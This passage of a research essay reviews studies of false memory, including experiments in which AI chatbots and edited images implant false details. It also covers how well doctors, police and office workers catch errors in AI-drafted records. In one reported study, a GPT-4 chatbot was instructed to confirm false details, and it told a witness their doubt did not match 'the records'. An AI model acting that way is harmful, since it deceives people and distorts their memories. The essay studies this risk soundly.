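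The review also describes a criminal case in which a record of a witness's own answers seems to have changed her memory. After a shooting at a campsite in Oregon in 2003, an injured woman failed to pick the suspect out of a photo line-up. While she was on medication and unable to speak, police got her to identify him by asking leading questions. About a month later she had no memory of that interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to remember him as the gunman. At trial she said she "always knew it was him." A court convicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. The leading questions may have influenced her as much as the record did.

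### False entries in diaries

Diaries are closer to Ana's log, because they describe ordinary days. In 1986 Barclay and Wellman mixed people's real diary entries with altered and invented ones and tested the diarists over the following months. Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg repeated the study with ten volunteers, who kept a diary for a week and took a surprise test four months later (*The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory*, 1997). In both studies, people fairly often accepted false entries as their own memories, though nobody had interviewed them repeatedly or pressed them to remember.

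In *Factors that influence the generation of autobiographical memory conjunction errors*, Devitt, Monk-Fromont and colleagues (2015) describe two later studies in which researchers combined true details from different diary entries. In 2004 Odegard and Lampinen tested 19 people six weeks after they finished their diaries, and the participants accepted 15.3% of the false combinations. Burt, Kemp and Conway tested 11 people on diaries from about 13 years earlier, and these participants thought they remembered 13.2% of the false combinations at least partly. The two studies used different tests and standards for acceptance, so the similar figures don't mean that delay is unimportant.

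These rates are far lower than the 78% for words added to saved lists, perhaps because the diarists were taking a memory test and had no trusted file in front of them, unlike an owner who consults her log for an answer.

Devitt and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 20 young adults each described 150 events from the past ten years and named a person, a place and an object from each. The researchers shuffled these details and, a week later, had participants imagine events that combined them. After another week, participants judged which combinations were real. They accepted more of the false combinations when only one detail came from another event than when all three came from different events, probably because changing one detail left the combination more plausible. They also accepted more of the false combinations they had imagined than of those they had not. Burt and colleagues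 had found no difference between partly and fully shuffled events, but they had kept all their combinations plausible.

Ana's false entry is partly true, because only the agreement is invented. Whether an entry describes something Ana did or something she thought may also matter. In *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories* (Conway, Collins and colleagues, 1996), two diarists recorded true and false events and thoughts for five months and were tested seven months later. They accepted false thoughts as true more often than false events. With two participants this is only a hint, but "Ana decided to hire the contractor" may be harder to catch than "Ana signed the contractor's quote".

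Conway's diarists recollected the true events but felt at most a sense of familiarity with the false entries they accepted. Odegard and Lampinen's participants, however, said they remembered most of the false combinations they accepted. Those entries consisted of real details, which may have brought real images to mind. People therefore can't always protect themselves from false entries by asking whether they remember an event or merely find it familiar.

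### When a genuine entry seems unfamiliar

People often forget things they recorded themselves. In the late 1990s, Lindsay, Read and two colleagues asked 36 people to reread eight entries from diaries they had kept 7 to 60 years earlier. Lindsay and Read report in *Adults' Memories of Long-past Events* that 29 of the 36 found at least one event that seemed memorable but that they couldn't remember. One had forgotten being treated for depression. Another wrote, "I could have been reading someone else's diary." In the comments that Lindsay and Read quote, people doubted their memories but not their diaries. That was reasonable because they had written the diaries themselves, but Ana might react the same way to a log she didn't write.

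How much people forget varies. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) cite a diary study by Wagenaar in which about 96% of events were retained after two years. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, the Belgian psychologist Gert Storms (2024) reports remembering 63.9% of 2,542 events from 24 years of his diary, which he had not reread. He was most likely to remember events he had often thought or talked about.

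Dates were much harder. Storms gave the exact date of only 2% of the events, and his estimates were off by about a year and a half on average. A false entry that only moved a real event to another day might therefore be very difficult to notice, even for someone who remembered the event well. This could matter if, for example, Ana and the contractor disagreed about when he had promised to finish.

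### Doctored photographs and video

In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) gave 20 adults a fake photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. Over three interviews, the participants tried to recall the ride and did exercises in which they pictured the scene. By the end, the researchers judged that half had complete or partial false memories. In a Scandinavian replication by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, nearly half of the participants said they remembered the fake event.

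Written accounts may be even more persuasive than photographs. In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, Garry and Wade found that a written story produced more false memories than a fake photograph. This matters for AI-kept records because most of them reach their owners as text.

A real photograph can also make a false story more convincing. In a study by Lindsay and colleagues described by the British Psychological Society, researchers falsely told adults that they had once got into trouble at school for putting a slimy toy in their teacher's desk. Of those who heard only the story, 23% formed false memories of the prank. Of those who were also given a real class photograph from that year, 65% did. A wearable camera could supply similar photographs. If Ana's log kept a real picture of the contractor in her bathroom next to the false entry, she might find the agreement easier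 to imagine.

Researchers have also used doctored video to mislead people about much more recent events. In 2009 Nash and Wade used it to accuse people of something they hadn't done. People may admit to an act they're accused of without believing they did it, so an experiment without an accusation is easier to interpret. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012), 20 people copied 26 simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, in front of a camera. Two days later they watched a video of the session that also showed two actions they hadn't performed.

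The participants rated their belief that they had performed each action on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 5.9 for the fake actions, 7.2 for real actions and 2.2 for actions they had neither performed nor seen in the video. The doctored clips therefore raised belief about three-quarters of the way from 2.2 to the level for real actions. It is hard to say how far this applies to important events, since few people would remember whether they had saluted during a long series of gestures. All these researchers made their fakes by hand, before generative AI could edit images and video.

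### Do people remember the event or only believe it happened?

As with the added words, someone who accepts a false entry may remember the event or only believe that it happened. In another case that Cochran and colleagues describe, an American investigator persuaded a murder suspect's ex-wife to tell the suspect, falsely, that he had confessed to her years before. The suspect denied it at first but later testified that he had confessed to her, though he said he had no memory of doing so.

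Studies that treat such belief as memory overcount false memories. Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of their participants came to remember committing a crime that never happened. *Deconstructing Rich False Memories of Crime* (Wade, 2018) argues that this figure included people who accepted the suggestion and speculated about the details without seeming to remember the crime. Under stricter definitions, about 30% had false memories and 43% had only false beliefs.

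A false belief alone could cost Ana the money, but the difference between a false belief and a false memory matters when someone corrects the record. Clark and colleagues told participants which clips were fake and asked again. Belief in the fake actions fell to 2.6, about the same as for actions nobody had suggested. Memory ratings stayed somewhat higher, at 3.7 compared with 2.6. Ana might likewise learn that the entry was false but still picture herself agreeing.

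A more serious problem with applying these results is that interviewers often pressed people to remember. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, includes an experiment by Hyman and Pentland with 65 students and an invented story about spilling punch at a wedding. Of the students who only thought about the event, 12% reported some false recollection, compared with 36% of those the researchers guided through imagining it.

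Repetition also makes false memories more likely. In another experiment by Hyman and colleagues, 51 students heard several true stories and one false one about their childhood from researchers who made clear that they expected full details. According to *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, none recalled the false event at the first interview, 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% at the third. Ana's assistant doesn't tell her to try harder to remember, so these percentages probably overstate how often one false answer would give her a false memory. But she might hear the same claim again whenever she asks about her budget.

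### Would Ana catch the false agreement?

People are probably more likely to miss changes after a longer delay. Cochran and colleagues describe a study in which people answered questions about their own misdeeds, such as cheating in an exam or shoplifting. The researchers then made two of the answers more incriminating, for example by changing "never" to "sometimes". People missed about 15% of these changes. In a follow-up experiment, people saw the altered answers a week after giving the originals, and they missed 36% of the changes.

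Both figures are much lower than the rate for switched faces, which people missed at least 74% of the time. People may have noticed these changes more often because being accused of theft is more serious than being given the wrong photograph. But they could also reject the changes without remembering any particular event. Someone who knows she has never shoplifted doesn't have to recall every shop she has visited. A habit of thinking over large purchases could help Ana in the same way.

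Ana is less likely to notice a false entry if it is plausible. The systematic review of false childhood memories lists two experiments by Pezdek and colleagues that compared plausible and implausible events. In one, 22% of participants formed at least a partial false memory of a plausible religious event and 6% of an implausible one. In the other, 15% formed one of getting lost in a shopping mall and none formed one of receiving an enema. Ana's false entry is closer to the plausible events. She also didn't write it, so unlike a witness or a diarist, she has no memory of making the record to compare with the entry.

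The study of misdeeds is probably the closest match, because its false answers were also about people's own conduct and could harm them. After a week, people still caught nearly two-thirds of the changes. Ana would probably do worse after several weeks, with an entry in which almost every detail is true. She should be more likely to notice an entry as out of place as the swimming pool.

Ana could also reject a true entry. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when the wrong action had led to them. Ana's certainty that she never agreed is a good reason to look for the contractor's written quote, but it doesn't prove that the log is wrong.

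## Do falsehoods from an AI change what people remember?

Unlike a doctored diary or photograph, Ana's assistant can respond when she questions a false entry. If she says she doesn't remember agreeing to pay the contractor, it can look up the entry and tell her that she did. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether falsehoods that an AI writes, speaks or draws change people's memories. If they do, Ana could lose the memory she needs to notice the error.

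### Questions from a police chatbot

For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery in a shop. The participants then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes. A control group of 50 received no misleading questions. The other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which included a false detail as if it were true. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

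Fifty people answered these questions on an online form, and 50 answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last 50 talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to support the false details. When a participant accepted one, the chatbot confirmed it and often elaborated. One participant wrote that they weren't sure there had been a robber with a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

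All 200 people answered questions about the video that day, and 194 answered again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details they accepted.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers, so people who talked to GPT-4 accepted an average of 1.8 of the five details. The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the form did, which suggests that the chat window itself made little difference. The GPT-4 chatbot was probably more misleading because of its replies.

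The effect was still there a week later, but smaller relative to the control group. At first, people who had talked to GPT-4 accepted over three times as many false details as the control group, and after a week they accepted less than twice as many. The control group may have picked up some of the details from the first memory test, which asked, for example, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. GPT-4's lead over the form shrank from about 15 percentage points to under eight, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 50.

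Chan and colleagues also report that people who had talked to GPT-4 were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. This partly counts the same result again, because the averages must include zeros for people who had no false memories. Any false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, yet the control group's average was 0.48.

Some participants may also have believed a detail without remembering it. They had learned that they were talking to a police chatbot, and someone who hears from the police that a robber had a tattoo might reasonably say "yes" because they trust the police.

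Ana's assistant could mislead her without being instructed to. If it retrieves the false entry, it will confirm the agreement for the same reason it confirms true ones. It could also mention the agreement in passing, by asking whether she wants a reminder about the 4,000 euros she promised the contractor. Like the question about the security camera, this would draw her attention away from the false part.

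The experiment had no human interviewer giving the same replies, so it doesn't support the claim by MIT Media Lab, where much of this research took place, that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which confirming feedback in witness interviews increased false memories, and a study in which a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test misled them about as much as a person did. A chatbot may therefore be no more persuasive than a human interviewer, but Ana's assistant is with her all day and has a record to refer to.

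### Reading a summary and talking about it

Ana can read her log herself or talk to the assistant about it. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of reading and talking.

The study's 180 participants each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. They then did a short unrelated task, and the researchers divided them into five groups of 36. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, which was accurate for one group and misleading for the other. Two discussed the article with a chatbot, which was accurate with one group and mixed falsehoods with true points with the other. The fifth group did neither. Everyone then judged whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

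People who talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a much weaker effect. According to the study's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was slight and could have been due to chance.

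If this difference is real, an assistant that discusses a false entry with Ana is more likely to change her memory than a log that only displays it. This may be because a conversation can return to the same falsehood, or because people have to think about a point to reply to it but can skim a summary without taking much in. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because discussing an article differs from reading a summary in all these ways.

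This experiment doesn't show that written records are safe. With 36 people in each group, an experiment will usually miss a difference smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the summary. The participants had also just read the article, when it was easiest to remember. Text clearly misled people in other experiments. The online form in Chan's experiment doubled the number of false memories, and Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* that errors in an AI-written police report impaired people's memory of an incident they had read about a day earlier.

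Ana may also believe a written entry without any change to her memory. She has a chance of realising the mistake later if she still remembers telling the contractor that she would think about it, but not if a conversation with the assistant has replaced that memory.

The conversation could also make Ana doubt a correct memory. Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their true memories than people in the honest groups. Chan and colleagues found no such loss of confidence, perhaps because their chatbot supported true answers as well as false ones. Losing confidence could harm Ana as much as forming a false memory, because she may accept the entry if she remembers putting off the decision but no longer trusts that memory.

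### Edited pictures and videos

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing photographs changes people's memories, using pictures they had chosen and edited themselves. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether edited photographs have this effect.

Researchers gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 pictures, including everyday scenes, politicians and news events. The participants then played Pac-Man before viewing more images or videos. One group of about 50 saw the same pictures again. Another saw versions in which AI had altered 12 of the 24, for example by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, made from either the original pictures or the altered set. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures,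 and could say they were unsure.

| Second set | Wrong about the original | Right about the original | Confidence when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of original pictures | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

People who saw edited pictures or videos of edited pictures had significantly more false memories than people who saw the original pictures. Those who saw videos of edited pictures were also about 19% more confident in their mistakes than those who saw the originals. The smaller rise in confidence for edited still pictures could be due to chance, as could the extra false memories among people who saw videos of the original pictures.

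These comparisons probably exaggerate the harm, because the first group studied the correct pictures a second time, and some of the gap between 18.9% and 31.4% may come from that extra practice. A group that saw no second set would have shown how much harm the edits did on their own.

All four groups saw a label describing the second set as AI-enhanced. The edits misled people despite the label, but without an unlabeled group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the label helped.

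Changes to the setting, such as the background or the time of day, seem to have had a large effect. People were wrong about 9.5% of these details after seeing the original pictures twice, 24.8% after seeing edited pictures and 33.3% after seeing videos of them. The comparison was exploratory, so these figures are only a rough guide. One of Wu's participants changed a setting in this way by adding sunshine to a photograph.

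### Is video more misleading than text?

*Synthetic Human Memories* had no group that read a false description instead of seeing a false picture. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison with deepfakes, videos in which AI replaces one person's face with another's. They told 436 people about six film remakes, two of which didn't exist. For three of the films, participants read only a short description. For the other three, they also watched a clip, which was a deepfake if the remake was invented. The table shows how many people claimed to know each invented remake.

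| Invented remake | Description and deepfake | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
| *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |

Text misled about as many people as video did, and none of the four small differences was statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues suggest that text may work well because readers have to picture the scene and can later mistake what they pictured for a memory. They give a similar explanation for Garry and Wade's result with stories and fake photographs.

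The average false memory rate of 49% is less convincing because it includes people who said only that they had heard of the remake, which was true once they had read the description. Those who had watched a deepfake could also truthfully say that they had seen a clip. The rate also excludes participants who weren't sure, which pushes it up. Many people gave up the belief easily. After the researchers revealed that some of the films might be invented, participants rated the likelihood that the invented films were real at 30 out of 100, compared with 66 for the real ones.

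Video may be more persuasive when more is at stake. Murphy and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Wade and others in which some people saw a doctored video of another participant cheating at a gambling task, while others only heard that the video existed. Those who saw it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. But a person may sign without remembering the cheating, because a video seems like strong evidence. A false clip in Ana's log could likewise persuade her that she had made the agreement, even if it affected her memory no more than a false sentence would.

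### Whose idea was it?

Besides reading what her assistant writes, Ana works with it on emails, plans and notes, which become part of her record. To judge such an entry later, she needs to remember which parts came from her. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this ability, called source memory, with 184 people.

The participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. They then wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and used a chatbot for the rest. When using the chatbot, they could paste in its text and delete parts of it, but couldn't type anything of their own. About a week later, they saw the sentences again without the original ideas. If they remembered working on one, they said whether they had produced the idea and the wording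 alone or with AI support.

| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying the source of ideas that they had taken from the chatbot and put into their own words. They were right less than half the time, so they mostly mistook the chatbot's ideas for their own. Yet they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong.

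Guessing could explain part of the fall from 92.4% to 37.7%, so the fall doesn't measure how much the chatbot damaged people's memories. Someone who recognised her own sentence might have assumed that the idea was hers too. She would then be right whenever she had done both and wrong whenever the idea had come from the chatbot, which would raise the first figure and lower the second. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that when people recognised a sentence, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the wording 62% of the time.

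People were therefore fairly good at telling their own words from the chatbot's, but much worse at telling where the ideas had come from. They may have found the wording easier because they could see it. More than half mentioned using stylistic clues, such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Those clues would help Ana less if her assistant had learned to write like her.

People also get confused in this way without an AI. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took turns solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's sentences, and later mixed up a large share of them. They also cite reports that people who brainstormed together unknowingly claimed one another's ideas. Their own study had no group that worked with a human partner, so it can't show whether a chatbot makes the problem worse.

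The mixed case is a natural way for one false entry in Ana's log to lead to others. Suppose the assistant finds the supposed agreement in the log and suggests confirming the price with the contractor, and Ana writes the email in her own words. When she comes across the email a few weeks later, she may remember writing it and conclude that confirming the price was her decision. The email is also a genuine record, so it would support the false entry if she checked one against the other.

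The same study directly tested whether people recognise false entries about their own work. Each participant saw the 40 sentences they had produced mixed with 20 they had never seen. They wrongly remembered working on 18% of the new sentences about unfamiliar problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on. The new sentences about familiar problems should have been easy to reject, because each contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean" for a kind of genetically modified kelp that collects plastic. So people accepted many false items that fitted the subject, even without a trusted record in front of them. All the participants had used the chatbot for half their work, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted fewer if they had always worked alone.

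### How far do these results apply to a person's own life?

Ana's memory of her conversation with the contractor should be harder to distort than the memories tested in these experiments. The participants saw a robbery involving strangers or read about shoplifting, once and briefly, and had no reason to care whether a robber had a tattoo. Ana was discussing her own money. Whether she agreed to pay is also the main point of the conversation, while many of the false details in the experiments were easy to overlook. Hedrih notes about the article study that people in daily life can also consult other sources, which for Ana would include the contractor's quote.

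Other differences make Ana more vulnerable. Her assistant has given her correct answers for months, but the police chatbot was new to the participants. In the MIT experiments, the AI supplied its falsehoods within minutes of the event, while Ana may hear one weeks later, when she remembers less. She may also hear it more than once, whereas Chan and colleagues' participants spent only 10 to 20 minutes with the chatbot and took their last memory test a week later.

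It isn't clear that experience with AI would help her. In Chan's experiment, people who had used chatbots less were more easily misled, but so were people with more experience of AI in general. These opposite effects are hard to interpret because the two kinds of experience presumably overlap a good deal, and because the researchers examined many other characteristics at the same time.

I would therefore not apply the 36.4% to Ana.

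The experiments make it likely that a false answer can change some people's memories of an event, but they give no reliable estimate of how often this would happen with an important event in someone's own life.

These findings also provide little evidence about reliance on AI records. Nobody in the robbery experiment watched the video expecting a device to keep a record of it for them, so the results concern what happens after people receive a false answer.

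MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie*, a 2025 Bloomberg column, quotes Pataranutaporn as saying "People don't usually question their own memory". So it matters whether Ana searches her memory before or after discussing 3 March with her assistant. If she discusses it first, she may find that her memory matches the assistant's account. That would be weak evidence that the entry is true, because her memory of the agreement may have come from the discussion.

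## Do people catch the errors in AI records they are asked to check?

Doctors, police officers and many office workers have to approve what an AI has written before it becomes the official record. They know they are supposed to look for mistakes, and they often check within hours of the event, when they still remember it well. If they still let many errors through, Ana is unlikely to do better some weeks later, when nobody has asked her to check her log.

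### Doctors and their notes

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's file. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that in Great Britain a scribe that summarises consultations for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that this exemption depends on the clinician's review.

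The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many people catch. In 2025 Biro and colleagues did this in a simulation where doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about equally badly with false statements and missing information. That rate doesn't separate dangerous errors from trivial ones. Because the messages were simulated, the doctors had no memory of a real conversation to compare with the draft.

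Other results are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each wrote a discharge note from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

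Some of these differences may come from how visible the errors are. Speech recognition often produces nonsense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the software turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A doctor can reject that without remembering the visit. One doctor told TechTarget that after a patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the AI concluded that she was vegetarian. A note with that mistake reads normally, so correcting it takes some memory of the patient or of what she said.

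Most of the evidence from real visits comes from doctors' own reports. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians in California who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of their own draft notes, typically about four hours after the visit. They found missing information in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real details wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

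Those are only the errors the physicians noticed. If they caught as small a share as Biro's doctors did, the true number would be three or four times higher, but Taylor and colleagues had no independent check to confirm this.

Editing records don't show whether people catch errors either. According to the scribe's vendor, the physicians left 15% of 960 notes unchanged. They may have had no reason to change those notes, since they found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed. Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are catching errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 changes that clinicians had made to 200 notes. Many of the changes corrected facts, such as a wrong dose, but others only put a patient's words into medical language or shortened the text. The sample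 included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show which errors they missed.

Clinicians don't accept every reply that AI drafts for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports overall use of 19.4% at one New York health system. These findings don't show how often clinicians notice errors, because a doctor who discards a draft for being too long might still have missed a false sentence in it.

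### Which mistakes are easy to sign?

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other runs of the models then tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error was not refuted. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 33 unrefuted errors and agreed with 32.

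Several of the errors closely resemble Ana's false agreement. In one consultation, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. In another, the note recorded a heart test as done when the patient still had to book it. A third doctor mentioned a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the products recorded the splint as applied. Two products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

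All of these entries would look normal in a patient's file, and Fox and colleagues expect such errors to be easy to miss. They didn't test this by giving the notes to clinicians to sign.

Missing information should be even harder to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI in legal work, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. That is too strong for a reviewer who was present. A doctor may remember that the patient mentioned losing weight and see that the note doesn't include it. Biro's doctors, unlike Maki's students, found omissions about as often as false statements. Perhaps they had a firm idea of what a good reply should contain, whereas Ana has no such expectations for a conversation about her bathroom.

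### Police reports

Police officers in some American towns and cities now use software that drafts their reports from body-camera audio. In Oklahoma City, Axon's Draft One software used the sounds and radio chatter picked up by a sergeant's microphone to write a report about his search for a group of suspects. He normally spent 30 to 45 minutes writing a report like that, according to Fortune (2024).

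The best-known error happened in Heber City, Utah, in December 2025. An officer's camera recorded the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI-written draft report stated that the officer had turned into a frog (Axios, *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, 2026). The department was testing the software at the time and corrected the report (Gov1, *Utah PD testing AI report writing software shares comical error*). Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* identifies the software as Draft One and reports that a second product, Code Four, also produced a report that needed corrections, after a traffic stop staged for a visiting reporter.

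The department caught the error about the frog, but anyone who read the report would have. If the film had instead contained a believable threat and the software had attributed it to a suspect, only someone who remembered the scene or checked the footage could have caught the error. Unlike Ana, officers usually have footage to check, but checking it takes up time that they use the software to save.

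Neither case shows how often officers catch errors. News reports are a poor guide to that, since they can only cover errors someone noticed, and this one became famous because it was absurd.

### Offices

A worker who approves an AI's summary often has the source material at hand and could check it in a few minutes. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz reported on six role-play experiments, with 1,370 participants in total, about why people don't check. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. One post falsely said the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order. The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the others that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

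In another experiment, which is closer to an AI-kept record, 160 retail workers received an AI summary of customer feedback. The summary included the claim that customers liked the colour options, although the feedback didn't mention colours.

People who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a measure of "AI complacency", the tendency to skip checks even when there are errors to find. People with higher scores were more likely to approve false material, and in the first three experiments each extra point went with 40% to 75% higher odds of accepting a false item. People who felt less accountable did not believe more strongly that the AI knew best. Le and Kunz claim that people check less when they don't expect to be held accountable for the result, which is more specific than Axios's summary that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

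The evidence that holding people accountable makes them check more carefully is weaker than it looks. Le and Kunz randomly assigned people to high or low accountability, but their main analyses compare people by how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their manager says.

Other work points the same way. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), staff of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said they checked AI text when outsiders might challenge it. The consultancy BCG gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document, containing several errors, and told each of them that it came from a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Fortune (2026) reports that people who were told it came from the AI "employee" found fewer errors and were more likely to ask a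 colleague to review the work.

People may be especially likely to leave the checking of meeting summaries to someone else, because the summaries go to everyone who attended and each reader can assume that another has checked. Le and Kunz found that complacency made people less willing to check, and that this effect was stronger when they shared a task with others. In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 19% of respondents described colleagues who skipped the review and left it to the recipients.

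Ana has no manager, but she would lose her own money. If accountability keeps people checking, she should check an entry about 4,000 euros more carefully than an employee checks a client's shipping terms.

### Why a good record is hard to police

People can stop looking for errors even when they will have to answer for them. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people watch a machine less closely because it seems to be working. In a classic 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for faults. They had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching its failures.

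However, people were very good at spotting faults when that was their only task. The problem seems to arise when they have other things to do. Similarly, in Le and Kunz's experiment about a customer's refund, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest among people who had a complicated task and imagined a heavy workload. Doctors with a full waiting room are in much the same position.

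People may also follow a machine against the evidence in front of them, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Correct suggestions also improved accuracy, so the difference between the two rates overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

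People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they aren't relying on a machine. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. When half the images contained one, people missed 7% of the targets, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything seem to need stronger evidence before they report a target. The same problem can arise with an AI scribe's notes even if a third of them contain an error, because most sentences in each note are right.

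Checking also becomes harder to justify as a record improves. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking everything then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). If 1% do, 27 minutes of checking saves six minutes on average. The study used these figures to test an AI reviewer, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model. Workers in the model can rationally check less, because the burden of a check on them differs from the harm an error does to the institution.

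People miss fewer errors in total when a record is more accurate, but each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed. At the rates from the 2005 experiment, a person who looked through 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets if half of the images contained one, and three of 10 if 1% did. People also have good reason to believe the entries around an error in a good record. Improving a record can therefore reduce the total harm while making things worse for the person whose entry is still wrong.

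### How would people do without the AI?

Most studies of AI scribes measure how much time and effort doctors save. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, note that the system works only if clinicians are good at reviewing notes and actually do it, and that the published evidence addresses neither point. Researchers who have looked at safety have often relied on clinicians to report errors in their own notes, as in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, but clinicians can't report errors they have missed.

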